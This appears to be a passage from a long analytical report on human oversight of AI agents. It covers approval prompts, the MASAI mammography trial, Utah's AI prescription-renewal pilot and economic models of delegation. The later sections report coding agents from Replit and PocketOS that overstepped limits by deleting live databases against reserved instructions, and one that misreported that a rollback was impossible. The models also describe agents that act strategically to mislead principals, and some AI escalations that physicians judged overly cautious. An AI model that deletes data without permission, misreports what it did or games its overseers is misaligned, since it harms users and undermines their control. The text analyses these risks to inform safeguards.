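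The best argument for approval is that it comes before the action, whereas a user who interrupts an agent halfway through deleting a folder has already lost half the files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, which suggests a compromise in which people monitor the reversible actions and approve the few they couldn't undo. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

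Monitoring also has requirements that a busy user may not meet. Passi and Singh (2026), who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents work fast and across many systems, so a small error can spread before anyone notices. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do and being able to observe it properly. In the tasks Anthropic studied outside Claude Code, people were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Complex work has too many steps to approve individually, but it is presumably also the hardest to follow.

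On balance, the evidence of fatigue is a much stronger argument against frequent prompts than against asking for approval at all. But making prompts rarer won't be enough, because the paid testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Prompts probably also have to ask about something the user can judge, such as which customers will lose their bookings if the command runs.

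### What people say they want

When asked in advance, people describe something close to partial delegation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 possible tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving physical health, mental health or professional work. In their own words, many favoured letting the AI do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept the final say.

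People who trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought it would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. Privacy concerns made no difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. None of the models in the earlier sections includes fulfilment as a reason for keeping a decision. A traveller who enjoys planning her trips may sensibly refuse to delegate even to an agent with no bias.

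In the experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants first read replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons the participant would not share. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. For new tasks, participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for them to review, or allow to act for them. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting.

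When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but disagreed with their likely decision. For the new tasks, this preference weakened and choices shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision, although no adviser was a consistent favourite. It makes sense that people would want to be challenged by an adviser they can overrule but would prefer an agent to agree with them if they can't overrule it.

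Both studies measure stated preferences about imagined tasks, while the behavioural evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users mostly write software. The findings therefore don't show that people say they want control and then give it away. They may be consistent, since someone who lets an agent run every command and then rejects its plan or its finished code has kept the final say over what matters to her. But final authority over the result doesn't help if a command has already deleted something, and we can't tell from a survey question about "final authority" whether the respondent had thought of that.

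### When several agents need the same person

An agent can also ask because it lacks information, whether or not the action needs permission. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic regards these questions as an important form of oversight. However, auto mode now nudges Claude to ask fewer of them, which reduces interruptions but leaves less of that oversight.

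*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice for several agents that share one busy person. Each agent is missing one fact. In each period it can search existing records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also ask the person, who answers at most one question at a time.

Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

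pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Suppose a travel agent program needs to know whether its user minds a late arrival. There is an 80% chance that her old emails contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 40% chance of succeeding. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three. At some point, asking her becomes the better option.

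An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. But its question may delay another agent's. If one agent asks whether the hotel should include breakfast while another is about to lose a cheap fare, the traveller should deal with the fare first. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other because both need the same person. In 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and it cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

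This changes the earlier calculation, which gave every human decision a fixed penalty c. With several agents running, the penalty for asking a question depends on what else is waiting. In the model, the person's answers are always correct, so it probably still understates that penalty. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, so an unnecessary question can also make later answers worse.

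### Who decides what is routine

All these systems let agents handle routine matters and save the rest for review, but often someone other than the user decides what is routine. The developer writes the default rules. An organisation can then tell the classifier which code repositories, storage and web domains to trust, so that it stops blocking what Anthropic calls "routine internal operations" in the settings guide. The classifier interprets these rules and settings case by case, along with what the user has said in the conversation.

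A user can reserve some actions for her own approval. If she tells Claude to wait for her review before deploying, the classifier will block deployments until she says otherwise. But the software doesn't store this instruction as a rule and may lose it when condensing a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

The default can also change without the user doing anything. When Anthropic described how it had built auto mode, the actions blocked by default included uploading code directly to a project's main branch, the version the whole team builds on. Its current documentation lists this as allowed by default, unless the upload breaks another rule, for example by exposing a password. A team that relied on the old default to keep a person involved now has to add its own rule requiring approval, though the new default may well be more sensible,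 since many small teams upload directly to the main branch every day.

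## Letting AI decide how much human review a case gets

Some medical AI systems leave the diagnosis or treatment to clinicians but decide how much of a clinician's attention each case gets. Like the classifiers that sort a coding agent's actions, they separate routine cases from those that need a closer look. This routing affects how much the clinicians know when they decide. The evidence is better than for coding agents, because one large randomised trial followed what happened to the patients.

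### Breast screening in Sweden

In traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial let software decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University. Radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

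*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) reports that, between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women tested whether AI support was reducing detection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Later results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed a clearer gain in detection and a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, with no significant rise in false positives.

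Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

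| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse.

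The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. So most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. The European position paper considers the second possibility less likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding those a round earlier could benefit women even if the interval-cancer rate barely changes.

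### Separating the routing from the advice

The AI group got both the routing and the marks on the images, and the comparison group got neither, so the trial can't directly measure the separate effect of each.

The lower workload must come mostly from the routing, since a mark on an image doesn't remove a reading. If each mammogram usually gets two readings, a 44% cut means that about 88% had only one reader. The extra detections more likely come from the marks and scores, because removing a second reader doesn't by itself find a cancer. It is still unclear whether the routing led to missed cancers, since two radiologists reading every marked mammogram might have found more than 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Finding out would take a trial with four groups, using routing alone, marks alone, both and neither.

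Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing routing alone. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading. But the AI could only add human review, so the result doesn't show that it is safe to let an AI reduce it.

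MASAI uses the same software to sort the mammograms and to mark them, which creates a danger. A cancer that the software overlooks will probably get a low score and no mark, so a single radiologist will read the mammogram with the least help from the AI. In the retrospective study that compared software versions, the version MASAI used gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A second reader would not have caught all of them, however. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the original mammograms for 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme and could see signs of cancer on only 37.

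A newer version of the software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. It was better than the earlier version on cancers that radiologists already find, but not on those they miss. A hospital that tests a routing system only on cases its own staff caught will therefore tend to overrate it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, but Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is meant eventually to let an AI renew prescriptions without prior human review. The AI would then choose which cases are routine and make the treatment decision in those, and physicians would decide only the cases it sent them.

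Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived laws barring AI programs from handling prescriptions, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for twelve months, extendable once by up to twelve more.

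A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares this with her record in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. It must send the case to a physician if the information conflicts, if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if her answers suggest a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

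The AI may renew only about 190 listed drugs, including common blood-pressure drugs, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems loose, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

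The memorandum, from May 2026, also proposed several changes to what the AI could decide. One was to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of drugs it could refill. Another was to have the AI ask patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots about signs of bleeding before each refill, and send any patient who reported one to a physician. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, records that one drug has since come off the list.

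The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much lighter check than the agreement requires. Seven months after its January 2026 launch, the pilot was still in the first phase, so it had not yet tested what happens when routine cases skip review.

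### What the reviewing physicians found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

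Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favorable figure. A second physician reviewed the cases that the first had queried, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But the second physician didn't see the cases that the first had approved, and might well have queried some of them. Both figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed something important that the AI failed to ask about. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

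These figures don't measure what happened to patients. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the AI and its physicians together, but it is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. The state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This answers the objection for the first phase but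 not for the third. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked in June for strong safeguards.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, also raised concerns that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, and that vendors may be able to change a system after its approval without the same scrutiny. The state has acted on the first concern by proposing that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service that says it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

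Utah has extended the approach to other kinds of care. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from Nolla Health that will write first-time acne prescriptions, again with three stages of physician review. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

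### Cases that never reach a physician

If an AI wrongly sorts a case as routine, the person who could have corrected the mistake never sees it, whereas an approval gate gives someone the chance to refuse a bad proposal. In Utah, the doctor who first prescribed the drug may not find out about the renewal either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to a renewal, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where connected medical record systems can retrieve it.

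Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI handles 10,000 renewal requests a year, 300 of which are unsafe to renew. It sends 2,800 requests to a physician, including 240 of the unsafe ones, and renews the other 7,200 itself. The physician catches 90% of the unsafe requests she sees.

| Arrangement | Requests the physician reviews | Unsafe renewals that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews everything | 10,000 | 30 |
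| AI routes the requests | 2,800 | 84 |
| AI routes, and the physician never makes a mistake | 2,800 | 60 |
| AI routes, and the physician also checks a random 5% of routine requests | 3,160 | 81 |

With routing, 60 of the 84 failures are requests the physician never saw, so giving her better training or more time per case can't prevent them. Routing may still be better. A physician who has to review everything may get tired and careless, as the testers of coding agents did, and if she catches less than 72% of the unsafe requests, more unsafe requests get through than with routing.

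The bigger problem is one-sided feedback. Once routine cases skip review, physicians will still see the escalated cases and report that some were unnecessary, but nobody will report the cases that should have been escalated and weren't. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more in response to the overly cautious cases. That is reasonable while physicians check every renewal. If the company kept tuning on feedback from escalated cases alone, the AI would escalate less and less, and its measured performance would improve even as more unsafe renewals got through. A company that pays for the physicians' time would also have little reason to object to fewer escalations.

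### Random audits

The remedy is to have a person review a random sample of the routine cases. In the example, a 5% audit catches only about three of the 60 unsafe renewals that the AI lets through, but it is useful because it lets the principal estimate how often the AI wrongly calls a case routine.

The estimate takes a while to become useful. About five of a month's 600 routine renewals are unsafe, and an audit of 30 has a 77% chance of including none of them. A monthly report of no errors would therefore be very weak evidence that the renewals were safe. Over a year, the audit would cover 360 of 7,200 renewals. If it found three unsafe ones, the total number of unsafe renewals could still be anywhere from about 12 to 174.

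An auditor can make better use of the same number of reviews by checking dangerous cases more often. Utah's list includes both folic acid and the blood thinner apixaban, and a flat 5% to 10% sample checks both at the same rate. The state could have physicians check half of the apixaban renewals and 1% of the folic acid ones, then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

The sample also has to be random within each group. If the AI chose which decisions to submit, it might pick those it was least sure of, and the audit would miss the errors it made with confidence. The physician also shouldn't know that the AI considered a case routine, since that could make her less careful. Mixing the audited cases with the escalated ones would keep her from knowing.

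An audit in Utah would also need information that the AI didn't collect. An auditor who read only the AI's interview would repeat the weakness of the first phase, so she should call some of the patients or look at their full medical records. Breast screening has an independent check of this kind, because a missed cancer is usually diagnosed eventually and doctors can trace it back to the mammogram. But when a patient on an outdated prescription feels slightly worse for a year, there may be no diagnosis that doctors can trace back to the prescription.

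## When an earlier delegated action settles a retained decision

A person can retain a decision in name but get to it too late, after a delegated choice has removed some of the options or made them too expensive. This is called preemption. For example, if an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lisbon for 3 May, the traveller still chooses the hotel, but only in Lisbon and from 3 May.

An agent can also influence a retained decision without removing any options, because seeing what the agent has already done may change what the principal wants. This milder effect is easier to measure, since doing so only requires changing the timing in the model of linked decisions.

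### Letting the agent move first

In the software example, the company set the testing budget while the agent controlled the redesign, and Alonso had both choose at the same time. Suppose instead that the agent redesigns the code first, and the company sees how much it has done before deciding how much to test. Alonso doesn't analyse this case, but the payoffs in the model are enough to work it out.

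As before, let the interaction strength β be 0.5 and the agent's bias a be 0.25. If the company sees y₂ days of redesign and believes the job's difficulty is θ, its best testing budget is θ + βy₂. The company doesn't know θ but can infer it from the redesign. If it expects the agent to redesign for kθ days, it takes θ to be y₂/k and sets (1/k + β)y₂ days of testing.

The agent anticipates this. Its best redesign is then also proportional to θ, and it matches what the company expects only if

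(1 − β²)k² − (1 + a)(1 + β)k − a = 0.

The positive solution is k = 2.63, so the agent redesigns for 2.63θ days and the company then tests for 2.31θ days. For a job with θ = 4, that means 10.5 days of redesign and 9.3 of testing. The company would have preferred 8 days of each (2θ), and the agent 10 days of each (2.5θ).

The agent makes the redesign longer than it would otherwise prefer because the company treats the redesign's length as evidence of θ. After a 10-day redesign, the company would conclude that θ was only 3.8 and set 8.8 days of testing. The agent accepts the extra half day of redesign to get more testing.

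The company still works out θ exactly, but it does worse than it would with vague advice. Its loss is 1.18 times the variance of θ, compared with 1.00 if it keeps both decisions and 0.84 if the two sides choose at the same time.

The loss has three parts. If the company already knew θ and both sides chose at the same time, the company would lose 0.33 because of the agent's bias. Letting the agent go first would raise this to 0.75, because the agent would redesign for 10 days instead of 9.3, knowing that the company would have to accept the result. The remaining 0.43 comes from the agent overshooting to make the job look harder.

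How much the order matters depends on the bias:

| Arrangement (β = 0.5) | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.25 | Bias 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent redesigns first, then the company sets testing | 0.20 | 1.18 | 4.38 |
| Both choose at once | 0.29 | 0.84 | 2.14 |
| Company keeps both | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Agent controls both | 0.16 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

When the bias is small, a company that insists on setting the testing budget itself should let the agent go first, because the company then learns θ and loses little, but when the bias is large, this arrangement is the worst of the four.

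These figures assume a strategic agent. If the agent instead redesigned for the 10 days it prefers, the company would lose 0.75. But if the agent's advice were as easy to correct as the advice of the language models Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested, the company would still do better to keep both decisions.

### When acting first helps the principal

Some economists recommend letting the agent act first because its action reveals what it knows. Gautier and Paolini, in *Delegation and Information Revelation*, study an organisation that chooses two projects in sequence. The best choice for both depends on the same unknown fact, which can take only two values. The principal delegates the first project, watches what the agent does, and then chooses the second herself.

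Suppose a traveller needs two tickets on the same route, one now and one next month. The right price is the same both times, and is equally likely to be $500 or $680. The agent is biased towards spending $100 more than the right price. If it only advises, it has a reason to lie when the right price is $500. Its target is then $600, and a traveller who trusted its advice would spend $500 if it told the truth but $680, which is closer to $600, if it claimed the right price was $680. The traveller therefore ignores the advice and spends $590 on each ticket, missing the right price by $90 both times.

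If the agent buys the first ticket, it spends $600 when the right price is $500 and $780 when the right price is $680. To pass off a $500 route as a $680 one, it would have to spend $180 more than it prefers on the first ticket, and the lie would bring the second ticket only $20 closer to its preferred price. It therefore buys the $600 ticket. The traveller sees this, works out that $500 was right, and spends $500 next month. She ends up with one ticket that is $100 off the right price, which with quadratic losses is better than two that are each $90 off.

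The agent can lie in a message without consequence, but if it lies through an action, it has to live with that action. The traveller should use this method only when the two possible prices are between $141 and $200 apart. If the gap is wider, she can get the information from the agent's advice without buying an overpriced ticket, assuming the agent is honest whenever honesty is an equilibrium. If the gap is narrower, the information is worth less than the $100 she would overpay.

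The result also depends on the traveller committing to make the second purchase herself. Gautier and Paolini point out that if she might delegate that purchase too, the agent could hide what it knows in the hope of controlling both.

In *Transferable control*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (2003) apply similar reasoning to what the agent wants. Their principal doesn't know whether an agent will cooperate, so she gives it control of an early decision and then chooses whether to go ahead with a larger project. Suppose a company is considering an agent for a large data migration. The company would gain $100,000 if the agent cooperated and lose $100,000 if it didn't. It can first let the agent run a small migration, where an uncooperative agent would do $20,000 of damage.

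If the agent has a 40% chance of being uncooperative, going straight to the large migration is worth $20,000 on average. Running the small migration first, and stopping if it goes badly, is worth $52,000. The small migration is worthwhile as long as the chance of an uncooperative agent is below 83%.

The trial is informative only if an uncooperative agent misbehaves during it. In the model, such an agent gains more by misbehaving in the trial than by being allowed to carry out the large project. An agent that cared more about the large project would behave well until it was given that project. Aghion and colleagues therefore find that the early task must be big enough to tempt an uncooperative agent to misbehave. If misbehaving on all the early tasks is worth 100 to the agent and the later project is worth 30, the company must delegate at least 30% of the early tasks to learn anything.

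In the software example, the early action changes which later choice is best, because a 10.5-day redesign needs more testing than an 8-day one. The early action has no such effect in either model. A $600 ticket this month doesn't make a more expensive one worthwhile next month, and a botched small migration doesn't make the large one harder to cancel.

The agent's overshooting is also part of the explanation. If β were zero in the software example, so that redesign had no effect on the value of testing, the company would still lose more by letting the agent go first (0.72) than by keeping both decisions (0.50). If the agent simply chose its favourite redesign instead of overshooting, the loss from letting it go first would be only 0.25.

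Gautier and Paolini's agent has to overshoot only if the two possible values are closer together than its bias. Otherwise, the action it prefers in one case is too far from the one it prefers in the other for imitation to be worthwhile. In the software example, θ can take any value from 0 to 10, so the company could always mistake the job for a slightly easier one, and the agent always does too much to rule that out.

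Letting an agent act first is most useful when there are a few very different possibilities and its action leaves the later decision open. For example, an agent might investigate whether a customer's complaint is about billing or a broken product, and refund $10 either way. Letting an agent set the scale of a project is less suitable because the scale limits what can be decided later.

### Actions that leave nothing to decide

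After a 10.5-day redesign, the company could still choose 8 days of testing, although it would no longer want to. But deleting, paying and publishing can remove the choice altogether. Once an agent has erased records, the company can't decide how long to keep them. If the agent has published an announcement, the company can take it down, but competitors who read it will still know what it said.

After an agent finishes work on one option, the alternatives usually remain possible, but switching to one takes additional work. Suppose a company has reserved the choice between two designs for itself, and its agent builds one of them in full, which takes ten days. The company would have preferred the other design, enough to spend up to six extra days of work to get it. Building that one now would take another ten days, so the company keeps the one it has.

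The company is right to compare the two designs as they now stand, so this isn't the sunk-cost fallacy. Any advantage worth less than ten days no longer matters, and an agent that favours one design can settle the question by building it before anyone asks. Cheap AI labour weakens this effect. If an agent can rebuild the software overnight for $50, the company can still switch designs, unless people must spend days reviewing the new version.

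### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meant to prevent any change to the live system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had therefore explicitly reserved the decision to change the live system for himself.

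The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have become permanent. An agent that has just made a serious error is a poor source on whether anyone can undo it.

The second case, from April 2026, involves PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An account in the AI Incident Database quotes Crane as saying that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

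The volume held the live database. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, that worked across the whole account. Euronews (2026) reports that the agent didn't ask for confirmation and that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

Early reports, based on Crane's account, said that the same call had wiped the backups. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster and has since recovered all the data.

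The agent's rule against destructive actions applied to git, the system that stores versions of code. In its later explanation, quoted by Gizmodo, the agent treated deleting a volume as far worse than anything the rule named and wrote that it should have asked first. A person would probably have applied the rule to databases without being told. But a user who lists reserved actions one by one will always leave some out, and here the user left out the most destructive action available.

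Both agents wrote dramatic confessions, and Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". The confessions are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action regardless of what caused it. The PocketOS token and the deletion request are better evidence, because Railway confirmed them.

The agents in both cases seem to have misjudged the consequences of their actions, whereas the agents in the economic models know exactly what their actions will do. Neither case shows an agent with a bias towards deleting databases, and a more honest or better aligned agent might have made the same mistake. Training that reduces bias is therefore not a substitute for limiting what an agent can access.

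We also can't tell from these cases how often such things happen, because routine sessions don't make the news. But the cases aren't isolated. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

### Keeping the decision open

The most direct remedy is to have the agent work on a copy. Programmers already do this with branches, separate versions of the code that somebody must merge before they take effect. Railway similarly collects server and database changes in a list that the user reviews before deploying them. After Lemkin's loss, Replit announced it would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was building a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

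A copy protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original from it. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, but its token also gave it access to the live one. The user therefore has to give the agent narrower access, which takes time to set up and sometimes blocks legitimate work. Abdelwahab admits that Railway offered narrower tokens, but says the easiest route produced one with far more access than the job needed.

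Drafts also don't prevent finished work from settling a decision. In the two-design example, the ten-day build would have had the same effect on a branch. The company could instead ask for a one-day sketch of each design before the agent builds anything. The sketches take two days and save six if the agent would have built the wrong design, so they are worthwhile if the chance of that is more than one in three. If the agent sketches only the design it likes, it still influences the decision by choosing the options.

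Delayed execution gives people time to notice a mistake. When the PocketOS agent sent its request, Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, carried them out at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. If the delay had covered the agent's request, the database would presumably still have gone offline, but PocketOS could have restored it immediately.

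The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. People will notice a missing customer database within minutes, but if a company uses a set of records once a month, the chance that anyone will need them in a given 48 hours is only about 7%. With a 30-day delay, people would notice nearly all such mistakes in time, but the company would have to pay for a month of extra storage and keep personal data that customers had asked it to erase. Delays also work badly for purchases, since a cheap fare may be gone by the time the delay ends.

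Backups can reverse an action even if no one notices it quickly, but restoring one loses any work done since it was made. With daily backups, that is twelve hours of work on average. Restoring can also undo things the user wanted to keep. The Stack quotes Replit's warning that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including later edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI.

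A backup must also be somewhere the agent can't reach. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that Railway kept the PocketOS backups on the same volume as the live data. Backups may also be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. The only way to find out beforehand whether backups are complete is to practise restoring them, which takes staff time. Even a complete backup can't reverse a payment or recall an email that has already been sent.

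Making everything reversible has a less obvious drawback, which follows from the argument for trial projects. Aghion and colleagues note that the principal can learn from how an agent uses control only if that control is irreversible for at least some time. If the company can overrule every bad choice at once, an uncooperative agent gains nothing by making one, so it behaves well. A clean record in a fully reversible trial is therefore weak evidence about an agent's aims. This matters less for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that confuses live and test databases will probably do so in a sandbox too.

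The principal's remaining option is to make the retained decision first. In the software example, the company would ask for advice, fix the testing budget, and then let the agent start the redesign. With a bias of 0.25, the company would lose 1.00 instead of the 1.18 it loses when the agent goes first. With a bias of 0.5, its loss would fall from 4.38 to 2.20. But with a bias of 0.1, its loss would rise from 0.20 to 0.39, because it would give up the chance to learn from what the agent does.

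A company does slightly less well by deciding first than by deciding at the same time as the agent, because the agent's advice gets worse again. A company that goes first sets the same testing budget as one that keeps both decisions, so the agent's urge to exaggerate rises from 15% back to 25%. Software could reproduce the simultaneous version by having each side submit its figure before seeing the other's, but then neither could adjust to the other's choice.

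For a trip, deciding first means the traveller picks the city and dates before she gives the agent her card. She might then choose Lisbon without knowing that flights to Porto cost half as much. To avoid this, she could let the agent search first without being able to pay, or give it a conditional instruction, such as "book Lisbon unless Porto is at least $200 cheaper". Both take more of her time than handing over the card, but much less than getting a refund on a ticket to the wrong city.

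## When selecting the options settles the decision

An agent that can search for tickets but not pay for them still determines which tickets the traveller sees. Searching, filtering and ranking can therefore settle a decision, even though the agent has done nothing irreversible and the traveller makes the final choice herself. People delegate these tasks readily because they look like preparation.

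### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike at first, and each has some probability of learning what the projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent does, she accepts its recommendation, because at least one project would be a disaster and she can't tell which.

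The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If a manager studies the options properly one time in five (E = 0.2) and her agent understands them nine times in ten (e = 0.9), the agent's choice prevails in 72% of cases and hers in 20%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

If the manager's favourite project is worth B to her and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, she gains (1 − αe)B by studying the options. With e at 0.9, that is 55% of B when α is 0.5, but only 19% when α is 0.9. So the better an AI agent's recommendations are, the less a principal gains by checking them and the more real authority the agent has. Relying on them is reasonable while they stay good, but a principal who has stopped checking may not notice if they get worse.

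Overload and urgency have the same effect. A principal who oversees too many matters learns less about each, and one who is short of time may approve a proposal without checking it. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent might delay a proposal the principal would dislike so that she has less time to check it, although the delay could make her suspicious.

In the model, leaving subordinates some real authority also has a benefit. People who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, so a principal does better when she is somewhat overloaded and can't interfere as much. This argument seems much weaker for AI agents, since software presumably searches just as hard whether or not anyone will overrule it.

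### How long a shortlist should be

Suppose the traveller asks an agent to shortlist hotels. She can judge a hotel correctly once she sees it, but she sees only those on the list. There are four, and the agent's developer earns different commissions from each:

| Hotel | Worth to the traveller | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 7 |

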